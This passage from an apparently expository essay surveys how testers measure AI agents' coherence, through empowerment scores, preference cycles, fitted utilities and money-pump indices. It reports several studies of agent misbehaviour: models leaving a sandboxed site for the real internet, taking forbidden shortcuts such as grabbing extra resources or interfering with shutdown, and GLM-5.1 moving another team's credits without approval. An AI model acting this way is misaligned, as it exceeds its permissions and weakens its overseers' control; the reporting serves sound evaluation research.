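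In the online shop, higher empowerment wasn't associated with better results. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment but solved slightly fewer tasks than the other agents. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already navigate the shop and were held back by their reasoning about prices. On the Reddit site, Qwen2.5 had quite high empowerment but did poorly, because in 40 per cent of its runs it left the simulated site for the real internet. Its actions strongly influenced what it saw next, but this didn't help with the task.

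In a customer-service test, small models invented many different invalid commands and got back many different error messages, which raised their empowerment above that of a larger model. All the models in this part of the test solved between 3 and 7 per cent of the tasks. A tester who used empowerment as a yardstick would have treated the variety of errors as an advantage.

### When fewer options are better

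Counterexamples to "more options are never worse" break one of the three assumptions in the proof. Bargaining breaks the assumption that nobody else reacts. Suppose a seller would sell a kettle for as little as £20 and knows that a buying agent may spend up to £30. The seller might hold out for £28. If the buyer's principal caps the budget at £23, and the seller knows that the cap is fixed, the seller does better by accepting £23 than by losing the sale. The agent then gets a better deal with fewer prices to choose from. Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment central to the theory of bargaining in the 1950s. The cap can backfire, since a seller who needs at least £25 will refuse to sell, but a principal who takes that risk isn't making a dominated choice.

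Temptation is a second exception. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a vegetarian dish but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger, so she may choose a vegetarian restaurant. They value a menu A as

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y are dishes on the menu. Here u ranks the dishes when there is no temptation, and v measures how tempting each one is. Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and v is 0 and 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. A menu with both is worth 10 − 3 = 7, because she still orders the vegetarian dish but has to resist the hamburger. If v for the hamburger were 8, she would give in, and the menu with both would be worth only 12 − 8 = 4.

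Her preferences among menus are complete and transitive, and they satisfy the independence axiom. Gul and Pesendorfer also stress that her preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime. She is coherent and still prefers fewer options, so a tester who counted the missing hamburger as a loss would be wrong.

Gul and Pesendorfer mention that extra options might also take effort to process, or might become more tempting as their number grows, but they leave these cases out of their model. In a paper accepted in 2008, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the model excludes some plausible forms of temptation.

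Even without temptation, considering more options can cost more than it saves. Suppose the best of three suppliers would save an agent's principal £10, and a list of 100 suppliers contains one that would save £11. If reading the long list costs £2 in tokens, the short list is better. Adding an inferior option can also change which of the others a language model chooses, as it did in the portfolio tests.

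### Preference for flexibility

The case for keeping options open is strongest when an agent doesn't yet know what it will want. An agent that knows its own tastes and faces no temptation judges a menu by its best item, so it never benefits from adding a worse one. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who consider a menu at least as good as any smaller menu drawn from it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

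Suppose a diner is equally likely to want curry or salad this evening, and will value the dish they want at 10 and the other at 2. A curry house and a salad bar are each worth an average of 6. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because the diner can choose after finding out which dish they want. It would make sense to pay extra for a table there, even though the diner will eat only one dish.

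A tester who looked only at the bill might think the diner had wasted the extra money. A passenger who pays £5 more for a refundable ticket and then travels as planned may look wasteful for the same reason. Both paid extra so that they could change their minds, and then didn't need to.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to people who want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others. These people act as if they had coherent beliefs about what they might want later, so preferring a larger or smaller menu isn't a sign of incoherence. The tester would have better evidence if an agent paid £1 to have the hamburger taken off the menu and then, having learned nothing new, paid £1 to have it put back, because the agent would have lost £2 and ended up with the original menu.

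A test of optionality by itself would have to satisfy the assumptions of the proof directly. A tester could tell an agent that its principal may need to cancel a booking, then offer two bookings that are identical except that one allows automatic cancellation at no charge. An agent that understood this and chose the other booking would have given up something useful for nothing. However, the option to cancel would belong to the principal, so this test has the same ownership problem as the shopping tests.

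### Agents that are supposed to stop

Ownership matters even more when a tester counts the agent's own options. An agent that sends its finished report and ends the session gives up everything it could have done next. An agent that refuses to use a colleague's password can reach fewer files than one that logs in with it. An agent that lets its principal switch it off gives up almost all its options at once. A test that rewards keeping options open would give all three lower scores, although each may have done what its principal wanted.

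For example, Song and colleagues changed the shop-administration site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could begin its tasks. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits of empowerment, while invalid attempts scored slightly below zero, which is possible because the estimates are approximate. Logging in was part of the job, so the higher score was a good sign. But Song and colleagues also suggest using empowerment to detect agents that gain more access than their designers intended, in which case the same rise would be a warning.

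Counting the principal's options instead would remove some of this bias. An agent that backs up a file before editing it keeps the old version available to the principal, while resisting being stopped takes away the principal's choice to stop it. Turner and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that maximised a human's empowerment behaved helpfully, while agents that minimised it behaved like adversaries. But a principal may still prefer a finished job to a wide choice of unfinished ones.

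*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how often agents try to gain such advantages for themselves. Ten models were given seven simulated office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking extra resources or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The rules forbade the shortcut in most versions of the tasks, left its status vague in one and allowed it in two. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

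Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the rules forbade it and the official procedure was available. They took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

The two versions that allowed the shortcut give the best evidence on whether the models wanted options for their own sake. Models took the shortcut in about 8 per cent of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5 per cent when it didn't. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and judged that 83 involved a shortcut aimed at completing the task. In 78 of those, the model's own explanation linked the shortcut to the task. They caution that behaviour doesn't reveal a model's motives, and the tasks were short. Still, the results give little support to the assumption that these agents valued extra resources or a longer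 life for their own sake.

In one version of a budgeting task, the official procedure could not cover the whole shortfall. GLM-5.1 made up the difference by transferring another team's credits without the required approval. GPT-5.5 reported how much was still missing and left the task unfinished. A test that counted the options each agent had left would have ranked GLM-5.1 higher.

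## Measuring coherence without a common good

Every yardstick so far works only if the agent wants more of something. A tester can drop that assumption by asking an agent to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether one ranking fits all the answers. This works even for outcomes that nobody can buy. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B, a small model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

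No set of scores can explain these choices, just as none can explain the diner's circular tastes in pizza. The tester doesn't need to know whether the model cares about age, health or status, and nobody has to give up any resource. But the tester must assume that each person is the same option in both pairs, which is a small version of Ngo's problem of exact return.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

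In the best-known test of this kind, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". Because a model's answers vary, they usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, which gives 20 answers per pair.

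They then fitted a formula in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). On each comparison, the model behaves as if it drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picked the higher one. The probability that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse 0. If both variances are 0.5, the model picks the kayak 84 per cent of the time, because Φ(1) is about 0.84. If both are 2, it does so 69 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, and the tester checks the result on choices left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues found that these held-out predictions were more accurate for larger models.

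Mazeika and colleagues measured transitivity separately by sampling sets of three outcomes and checking how often a model's choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce them 25 per cent of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

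In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 newer models choose between two questions and then answer the one they chose, whereas models in the earlier study only had to name a letter. Preference cycles again became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67.

### Changing one statement at a time

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting what the agent will do when the options change. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with statements taken mostly unchanged from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each statement into a ladder of seven versions, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above. Its instructions suggested, for example, varying a generator from poor to excellent. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained.

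The researchers compared every version with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a good generator to a mediocre one, the good one should beat any outside statement at least as often as the mediocre one does. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement therefore gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the versions improve. Each model produced 3,000 curves.

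On average, only 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell. Yet when models chose directly between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. They evidently recognised the better version but didn't always apply that judgement in other comparisons.

The held-out test gave a more favourable result. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a formula to 80 per cent of the pairs, using the version's place on the ladder and the identity of the outside statement, and then predicted the model's choices in the other 20 per cent. Given one trial in which the model had chosen the ladder statement and one in which it hadn't, the formula assigned the higher probability to the first trial 91.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the places on the ladder, the figure fell to 66.4 per cent, staying above 50 because the models chose some outside statements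 more often than others. The models therefore responded to improvements, with local reversals.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. Their evidence supports this for fine distinctions, but a curve can fall without the preferences forming a circle. If version 4 beats an outside statement in every trial and version 5 beats it in 80 per cent, the curve falls, but the model still usually prefers both versions to the outside statement. A circle requires version 4 to win more than half the time and version 5 less than half. The test is also strict, because a single dip fails the curve. If each of six steps had an independent one-in-twelve chance of a dip, about 59 per cent of curves would pass ((11/12)⁶ ≈ 0.59). The pass rate of 59.5 per cent is therefore compatible with the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that the rate of circles was below 1 per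 cent in their largest models.

### Reasoning and scale

The researchers ran six models with reasoning switched off and on. The table shows the share of curves that never fell.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
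| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and Mini beat the full-size model in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But reasoning helped Opus and Nemotron only a little and made GLM worse, so the large gains may be specific to the GPT-5.4 family.

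The models are also hard to compare because some are more decisive than others. A model that prefers curing a disease to any generator, however good, produces a flat curve, which passes easily. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but showed a statistically significant trend in only 58 per cent of its curves, the lowest share of any model. GLM-4.5 Base, which lacks the usual training as an assistant, passed on only 10.1 per cent of curves but showed a significant trend in 87.4 per cent. The researchers read its probabilities directly instead of counting answers, so even a tiny dip probably counted as a failure. These results are good evidence against a simple rule that bigger models are more coherent, but weaker evidence about which model is the most coherent.

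### How position and chance create or hide circles

Some models favour whichever option comes first. Suppose a model always answers "A". If the tester shows each pair once, in random order, the model's choices are effectively random and form circles 25 per cent of the time. If the tester shows each pair in both orders and averages the answers, every pair is a tie and the circles disappear. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, the model would choose each step of every ladder in half the trials, so all its curves would be flat and it would score 100 per cent. The bias would show only in the direct comparisons within a ladder, where the model would be right half the time.

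Mazeika and colleagues average a model's choices over both orders of the options because they think models use position to express indifference. When choosing between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. This fits the portfolio tests in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where position mattered most when the options were nearly tied.

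The reading is less convincing when the bias is very strong. On a set of professional tasks, Wang and colleagues estimated that listing an option first made the odds of Llama 3.3 70B choosing it 257 times higher. When they excluded models with strong position biases, the link between capability and fewer circles on these tasks became too weak to distinguish from chance. On the ordinary questions, the correlation weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60. They prefer to keep the biased models in, arguing that a circle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for someone who will act on a model's single answers, but a tester who wants to know how the model ranks the options should balance the order in which they appear.

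Random sampling causes a similar problem. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. If the tester takes one answer per pair, the chance of seeing a cycle in either direction is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent for a model that chooses at random. With 20 answers per pair, the majority answers reveal the true cycle only about 43 per cent of the time, because a tie or a chance reversal in any pair hides it.

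Chawla and colleagues tested whether chance alone could explain the inconsistencies they saw. If a model chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, it should choose x over z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. They simulated models with a single ranking and random noise, and found that the real models broke this rule by more than the simulated ones, even when the prompt and the order were kept fixed.

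However, their simulation assumes that every option is equally noisy, while Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets the noise vary between options. Suppose x and y have average utilities of 0.4 and 0 and variances of 0.02, and z has an average of −0.4 and a variance of 4. Under the formula, x beats y 98 per cent of the time and y beats z 58 per cent, but x beats z only 66 per cent. A single ranking can therefore break the rule. It can't produce a true majority circle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time under the formula.

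Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model mixes several rankings, each consistent in itself, much as a group of consistent voters can produce a circular majority. In most cases, allowing up to five rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as allowing only one. But the models also broke the rule when asked which of two cities had more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to rank Denver third among 50 cities in some answers and forty-first in others. A circle can therefore come from confused beliefs as well as conflicting preferences.

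### What the fitted utilities leave out

A tester who finds circular preferences among three options doesn't know how much they matter, because the options might differ by a penny or by a life's savings. The fitted utilities don't help, because their unit is arbitrary. Multiplying every average and standard deviation by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A wide gap between two utilities means that the model chooses reliably between the options, which doesn't imply a strong preference. For example, a model may pick £10 over £9 every time, although only £1 is at stake.

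These tests also miss an agent that consistently chooses the worse option. Suppose a shopping agent is offered identical kettles at £25, £30 and £35, and always buys the more expensive of any two. Its preferences contain no circle, and a utility function that rises with price predicts every choice. In general, reversing all of an agent's choices reverses the direction of each circle and the sign of each utility, so the number of circles and the accuracy of the predictions stay the same.

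Ajayi and colleagues' ladders would catch such an agent, because its curves would fall as the versions improved. But each ladder still depends on a good, a property such as the quality of a generator, of which more is supposed to be better. The ladders therefore replace one common yardstick with a hundred small ones, and each needs its own check. Direct comparisons within a ladder provide that check, just as offering an agent a free dollar shows whether it wants dollars.

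An agent that ranks outcomes consistently also may not act on that ranking elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they had ranked highly in return for better essays, translations and other writing. They conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate the model. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences estimated from the actions models chose under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's ranking of countries changed with the setting in which it was deployed, so a tester should keep the setting fixed, as in the shopping tests.

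### From a circle to a loss

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that circles are built into how language models work, and that they make the models exploitable. A model gives probabilities to possible answers, and these may reflect several rankings at once. Suppose the rankings of three actions have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
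| A, then B, then C | 0.4 |
| B, then C, then A | 0.2 |
| C, then A, then B | 0.2 |
| C, then B, then A | 0.2 |

A is above B in the first and third rankings, which have a combined probability of 0.6. B is above C with the same probability, and C is above A with the same probability. A model that always gives its most probable answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A model that samples its answers can also choose in a cycle whenever two rankings have nonzero probability, because it may use one ranking for some pairs and the other for the rest. Goldstein adds that greater scale won't remove the problem, because training rewards models for spreading their probabilities.

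The argument shows that circles are possible, but not that they are common. If one ranking has a probability above 0.5, the most probable answers all follow it and no circle appears. Goldstein leaves open how uncertain models are about their preferences. The low rates that Mazeika and colleagues found suggest that circles are mostly weak or rare for large models and statements of this kind.

To show how circular choices could lose money, Goldstein imagines asking a model, "Would you pay a small price to have A rather than B?", and then the same about B and C, and C and A. A model that answers yes each time can end where it started with less money. But this assumes that the model is as likely to pay for an option as to choose it when no payment is involved. A model could choose A over B and still decline to pay for the swap, as the pizza diner would if the price were too high.

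The money must also be worth something to the model. Goldstein allows that a model with hidden goals might not care about its winnings in an imaginary casino. The model must also answer each question in a separate conversation, because in a single conversation it could see its earlier choices and keep to them, much as Thornley's policy protects an agent with gaps in its preferences. Goldstein suggests that people might one day use money pumps to drain the resources of a dangerous AI. That would work only if the AI controlled the money and kept accepting swaps without regard to its earlier ones.

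### With and without a resource

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, return to money as a unit of measurement, but they ask a model what a given person would pay for various items. If the model estimates that the person would pay £30 for a kettle and £20 for a toaster, it should also estimate that the person would pay £10 to swap the toaster for the kettle. If it estimates £15 for the swap, its answers are inconsistent by £5. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. Their test measures the size of the inconsistency, and it requires only the person, not the model, to value money.

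Tests with a price and tests without one detect different faults in an agent that makes its own choices. The table applies when the agent's buyer wants to save money and the tester balances the order of the options.

| Agent | Choices among three kettles | Two identical kettles at £25 and £30 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks steel over glass, glass over plastic and plastic over steel, but the cheaper of two identical kettles | Circle | Never overpays |
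| Always picks the most expensive kettle | No circle | Overpays every time |
| Always picks the first kettle shown | No circle | Overpays half the time |

Coherence tests that use choices without prices work even when the tester can't guess the agent's goals or when nobody trades the outcomes, and they use up no resources. Prices can measure the size and direction of a loss, but only for an agent or a buyer who wants the money.

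A tester can use both methods on the same agent, first checking whether its choices form a cycle when swaps are free, then charging for each swap. If the agent completes the cycle for free but refuses to pay even a penny to swap, its choices are inconsistent but cost no one any money. If it pays £1 for each of three swaps and ends with the kettle it started with, the inconsistency has cost it £3.

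## One record scored in different units

The choice of resource can determine which of two agents looks wasteful. Suppose an agent can reach the same correct answer by either of two routes, P and Q, and knows beforehand what resources each will use.

| | Route P | Route Q |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Time | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Data bought | $3 | $1 |

If the tester counts only tokens, Q is dominated, because it uses 30,000 more tokens for the same answer. If the tester counts only time, only purchases, or both, P is dominated. If the tester counts tokens along with time or purchases, neither route dominates the other.

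A tester can still rank the routes by putting a price on tokens. At p dollars per million tokens, P costs 3 + 0.02p dollars and Q costs 1 + 0.05p. At $10 per million, that makes $3.20 for P and $1.50 for Q. At $100, P costs $5 and Q costs $6. The two are equal when

3 + 0.02p = 1 + 0.05p, or p = 2/0.03 ≈ $67.

If the user pays for tokens at a known rate and cares only about the total bill, that rate determines p and the cheaper route dominates. If the user has a flat subscription, the tester has to choose p. Even a known rate can change, and an increase from $60 to $70 would reverse the verdict on the same record. Wu and colleagues used abstract units in EcoAgent-Bench because providers' prices and tools change over time.

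Adding the user's time moves the reversal point again. At the hourly wage of $33.54 that Sun and colleagues used, the four minutes Q saves are worth about $2.24, so P becomes the better route only when tokens cost more than about $141 per million.

Looking at an agent's choices together can sometimes reveal a mistake even without a price for tokens or time. Suppose the agent takes route P, which costs $2 more than route Q and takes 4 minutes longer but saves 30,000 tokens. In a second task, it uses 60,000 extra tokens to save $1 and 2 minutes. Either choice could be sensible on its own, but reversing both would have given the same two answers with 30,000 fewer tokens, $1 less spending and 2 minutes less waiting. The pair is therefore dominated at any exchange rate, like Alice's fruit trades. This works only if the resources add up across the two tasks, so that a token saved in one is as good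 as a token saved in the other.

### The cost of counting everything

A cautious tester might count every attribute that could matter to the agent, but dominance then becomes rare. Suppose two options differ in k independent attributes, each equally likely to favour either option, with no ties. The first option wins on all k with probability (1/2)^k, and so does the second. The chance that one dominates the other is therefore

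2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k).

This is 1 in 2 for two attributes, 1 in 4 for three, 1 in 16 for five and 1 in 512 for ten.

Counting more attributes produces fewer false positives but also fewer correct detections. A tester who ignores tokens will wrongly call P dominated if the user pays for them. But if the user has a flat subscription and doesn't care about tokens, P is dominated, and a tester who counts tokens will miss it.

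Real attributes are seldom independent. Tokens and time often rise together. If they always did, they would act as a single attribute, and with five attributes the chance that one of two options dominates the other would be 1 in 8. When agents work in parallel, however, they use more tokens to save time, which makes dominance rarer. Comparing the chosen option with more alternatives makes a dominated choice easier to detect, because with five independent attributes, each random alternative has a 1 in 32 chance of beating it on all of them. But a tester should count only alternatives that the agent knew about.

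The test based on Afriat's theorem, which looks for cycles in a record of purchases, has a similar weakness. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measured what share of all possible ways to spend a set of budgets would pass it. In their illustration with two budgets, 82 per cent pass when there are two goods and about 95 per cent when there are three. In simulations where prices varied as much as in real grocery data, more than 90 per cent of the possible choices over ten purchases passed once there were nine goods. With 50 purchases, the pass rate rose more slowly as goods were added, but it still reached 95 per cent with 20 goods.

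This is because a cycle must include at least one basket that is affordable at prices that are higher on average, relative to the budget, than those at which the buyer chose it. Such a basket has to be weighted towards the goods that are cheap at the other prices, and spending at random across many goods rarely produces a basket weighted heavily enough.

Extra assumptions restore some of the test's power. With 24 goods and ten purchases, almost everything passes. If the tester divides the goods into six groups of four and assumes that the agent's ranking within each group doesn't depend on the other groups, at most 7 per cent of choices pass. But an agent that fails this stricter test may still be coherent, because it may violate only the added assumption.

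### Measuring the size of a violation

Economists have two common ways to say how serious a cycle is. The older is Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. Write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. Normally, a purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over any other that would have cost no more. Afriat's index weakens this rule by a factor e between 0 and 1, so that buying x at prices p reveals a preference over y only if

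p·y ≤ e(p·x).

For example, at e = 0.9 the tester ignores any alternative that would have saved less than 10 per cent. The index is the highest value of e below which the record contains no cycle with a strict preference, so a consistent agent scores 1.

The other is the money pump index, the share of spending that a trader could extract from a cycle, which comes from Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. For a cycle of two purchases, x at prices p and y at prices q, it is the savings passed over divided by the total spent:

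[p·(x − y) + q·(y − x)] / (p·x + q·y).

Suppose an agent buys maps and photographs by the gigabyte, and their prices swap from one week to the next.

| | Price of maps | Price of photographs | Bought | Spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | $2 | $1 | 4 GB of maps, 1 GB of photographs | $9 | $6 |
| Week two | $1 | $2 | 1 GB of maps, 4 GB of photographs | $9 | $6 |

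The cycle disappears when 9e falls below 6, so Afriat's index is 2/3 and the implied waste is 1/3. The money pump index is (3 + 3)/(9 + 9), which is also 1/3. The agent could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite order for $12 instead of $18.

The two measures agree here because the agent passed over the same saving each week. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example with equal budgets in which the measures differ. The other basket would have saved 50 per cent in one period and 20 per cent in the other. The waste is 20 per cent by Afriat's index, because ignoring savings of that size is enough to break the cycle. It is 35 per cent by the money pump index, which is the average of the two savings.

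The difference is large in practice. Echenique and colleagues applied the money pump index and Afriat's index to the supermarket purchases of 494 households, including the 396 inconsistent ones that Kader later studied. Among cycles of two purchases, the median waste was about 6 per cent by the money pump index and 2.4 per cent by Afriat's. The correlation between the measures fell from 0.78 for cycles of two purchases to 0.52 for cycles of four. Echenique and colleagues only searched cycles of up to four purchases, but Kader's money pump estimates for cycles of every length were close to theirs.

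Six per cent is about $13 of an average monthly food bill of $213, and it may come from errors in the recorded prices rather than from shoppers' mistakes. The records contain shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons and paid less. After allowing for price errors of that size, Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. A tester who sets the prices for an AI agent knows them exactly, but random variation in the agent's answers can still produce small cycles.

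Echenique and colleagues also simulated households that spent the same budgets at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 had any cycles. The simulated households therefore looked far more rational than the real ones, as expected if a test with many goods is easy to pass by luck. A tester should put a random chooser through the same test before treating an agent's pass as meaningful.

### Where the indices mislead

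A small change to the example gives odd results on both measures. Suppose the agent buys 5 GB of maps and 2 GB of photographs in week one, for $12, and the same basket as before in week two. The week-one basket would now cost exactly $9 in week two, the amount the agent spent that week. The money pump index is 6/21, or about 29 per cent. Afriat's index is 1, a perfect score, because any reduction in e, however small, breaks the tie and removes the cycle. If the agent had bought slightly more in week one, that basket would have cost more than $9 in week two, and the money pump index would have fallen to zero.

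*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) discusses both problems and proves that the tester can avoid the first by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, so that exact ties almost never occur. The jump in the money pump index remains, which matters most to developers who want to use the score in training, where a small improvement in behaviour should produce a small improvement in the score.

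The word "waste" is also a problem because no increasing utility function fits a record with such a cycle, which leaves it unclear what the agent could have achieved for less money. Echenique therefore objects to describing an index of 0.8 as 20 per cent of income wasted. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by giving it a more exact meaning. For the agent's index of 2/3, this means that under any continuous and strictly increasing utility function, the agent could have saved about a third or more on at least one purchase without ending up with a worse basket. Under some such function, it could not have saved materially more than a third on either purchase.

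The amount wasted still depends on the utility function. If a gigabyte of maps is worth two gigabytes of photographs, the first purchase in the table wastes nothing. The second wastes $6 of the $9, because 3 GB of maps would have been just as good for $3. If maps and photographs are worth the same, each purchase wastes $4, because 5 GB of the cheaper kind would have been just as good for $5. Polisson and Quah's reading is sound, but it is about the worst purchase under each utility function, so it doesn't imply that the agent wasted a third of its money.

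Afriat's index also does not measure how often an agent is inconsistent. Echenique compares two buyers who switch between the same two sets of tastes. One switches for a single period out of ten and the other switches every period, yet both score 0.8. A tester could add the Houtman–Maks index, which counts how many purchases one must drop to make the rest consistent. The count is one for the first buyer and five for the second. For a language model, this would distinguish an occasional odd answer from two competing sets of preferences.

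A trader could exploit some records that contain no cycle. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives the example of a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when they cost $1 apiece, and two of each when they cost $2 apiece. Buying the larger basket in the cheaper period would have cut the total from $10 to $8. But the consumer may have wanted more in the second period because of a holiday, and even at first-period prices the larger basket cost more than they spent in that period. An agent might similarly buy more data during an emergency, when the price is high. The money pump index does not count this as waste, because it includes savings only within a cycle, where the buyer could afford the other basket each time. A tester who looks for the cheapest way to rearrange all the purchases would wrongly count it as waste.

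### Why leftover money has to matter

In the first version of the map example, the agent spent $9 in week one when the other basket cost $6. Under the test, this means that it *strictly* preferred what it bought, because with the $3 difference it could have bought the other basket and a little extra data. If more is better, this larger basket is better than the other one. The agent didn't choose the larger basket either, so what it bought must be at least as good as the larger basket, and therefore strictly better than the other one. The same reasoning in week two gives the opposite strict preference, which contradicts the first.

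Without the assumption that more is better, the argument fails at the step with the enlarged basket. If the agent needed only 1 GB of each kind of data to finish its task, the two baskets were equally good and it had no use for extra data, so its preferences among baskets contain no contradiction. A language model dividing an imaginary budget may not meet even the weaker assumption that Dziewulski and colleagues allow, unless the prompt gives it a reason to want what it buys.

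### Tests on language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in four areas: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Andrews reports that its average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997 in every area, which implies waste of less than 0.3 per cent and is better than people scored in comparable experiments. But each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets.

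Andrews suggests that richer tests could reveal more, since it is easy to ask a language model many questions. Crawford and Tian's results imply that the extra questions should cover more budgets with the same few goods, because adding goods makes the test easier to pass even though the task looks harder.

Studies conflict on whether giving a model a role affects its consistency. Andrews cites one in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models substantially less consistent. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites another in which such roles changed models' preferences but had little effect on their rationality scores. In the second study, smaller models scored lower when each question came in a separate conversation, where they couldn't see their earlier choices. Andrews recommends keeping the same role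 within each batch of questions but varying the wording, and counting any contradiction between rewordings as a violation.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applies Afriat's index to moral questions. Models answer the same survey several times, each time with a different but overlapping set of permitted answers, and these sets serve as the budgets. A high score means that some stable ranking nearly explains the answers, though as Andrews stresses, a coherent model can still have terrible goals.

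### Whose exchange rate

For a single user with fixed exchange rates, the choice of unit doesn't affect which route is cheaper. At $100 per million tokens, route P costs $5, equivalent to 50,000 tokens, and route Q costs $6, equivalent to 60,000 tokens, so P is lower in either unit. With several users whose exchange rates differ, changing the unit can reverse the ranking.

Suppose Ana and Ben share an agent. A faster mode would save each of them 4 minutes per task and cost each $2. Ana values a minute at $1 and Ben at 20 cents.

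| Net gain from the faster mode | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | 4 − 2 = +$2 | 0.80 − 2 = −$1.20 | +$0.80 |
| In minutes | 4 − 2 = +2 | 4 − 10 = −6 | −4 |

The faster mode is worth having when scored in dollars but not when scored in minutes, even though neither person's preferences have changed. The results differ because Ben's $2 is worth ten minutes to him.

Brekke (1997), in *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis*, showed that public projects raise the same problem. A numeraire is the good in which an analyst expresses every gain and loss. A person who values that good less needs more of it to express the same benefit, so their interests weigh more in the total. Counting in money therefore favours those who value money least, such as Ana. In *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?* (1993), Brekke compared money with units of environmental quality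 and found both equally natural. He did not call money biased, because there was no correct unit to compare it with.

Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, replied that a properly conducted analysis gives the same answer in any unit. In the example, adding dollars treats a dollar as equally important to Ana and Ben. To keep that judgment when counting in minutes, the tester has to give each of Ben's minutes a fifth of the weight of one of Ana's. The total is then 2 − 6/5 = 0.8, so the faster mode again comes out ahead. Adding unweighted minutes instead treats a dollar of Ben's as five times as important as one of Ana's.

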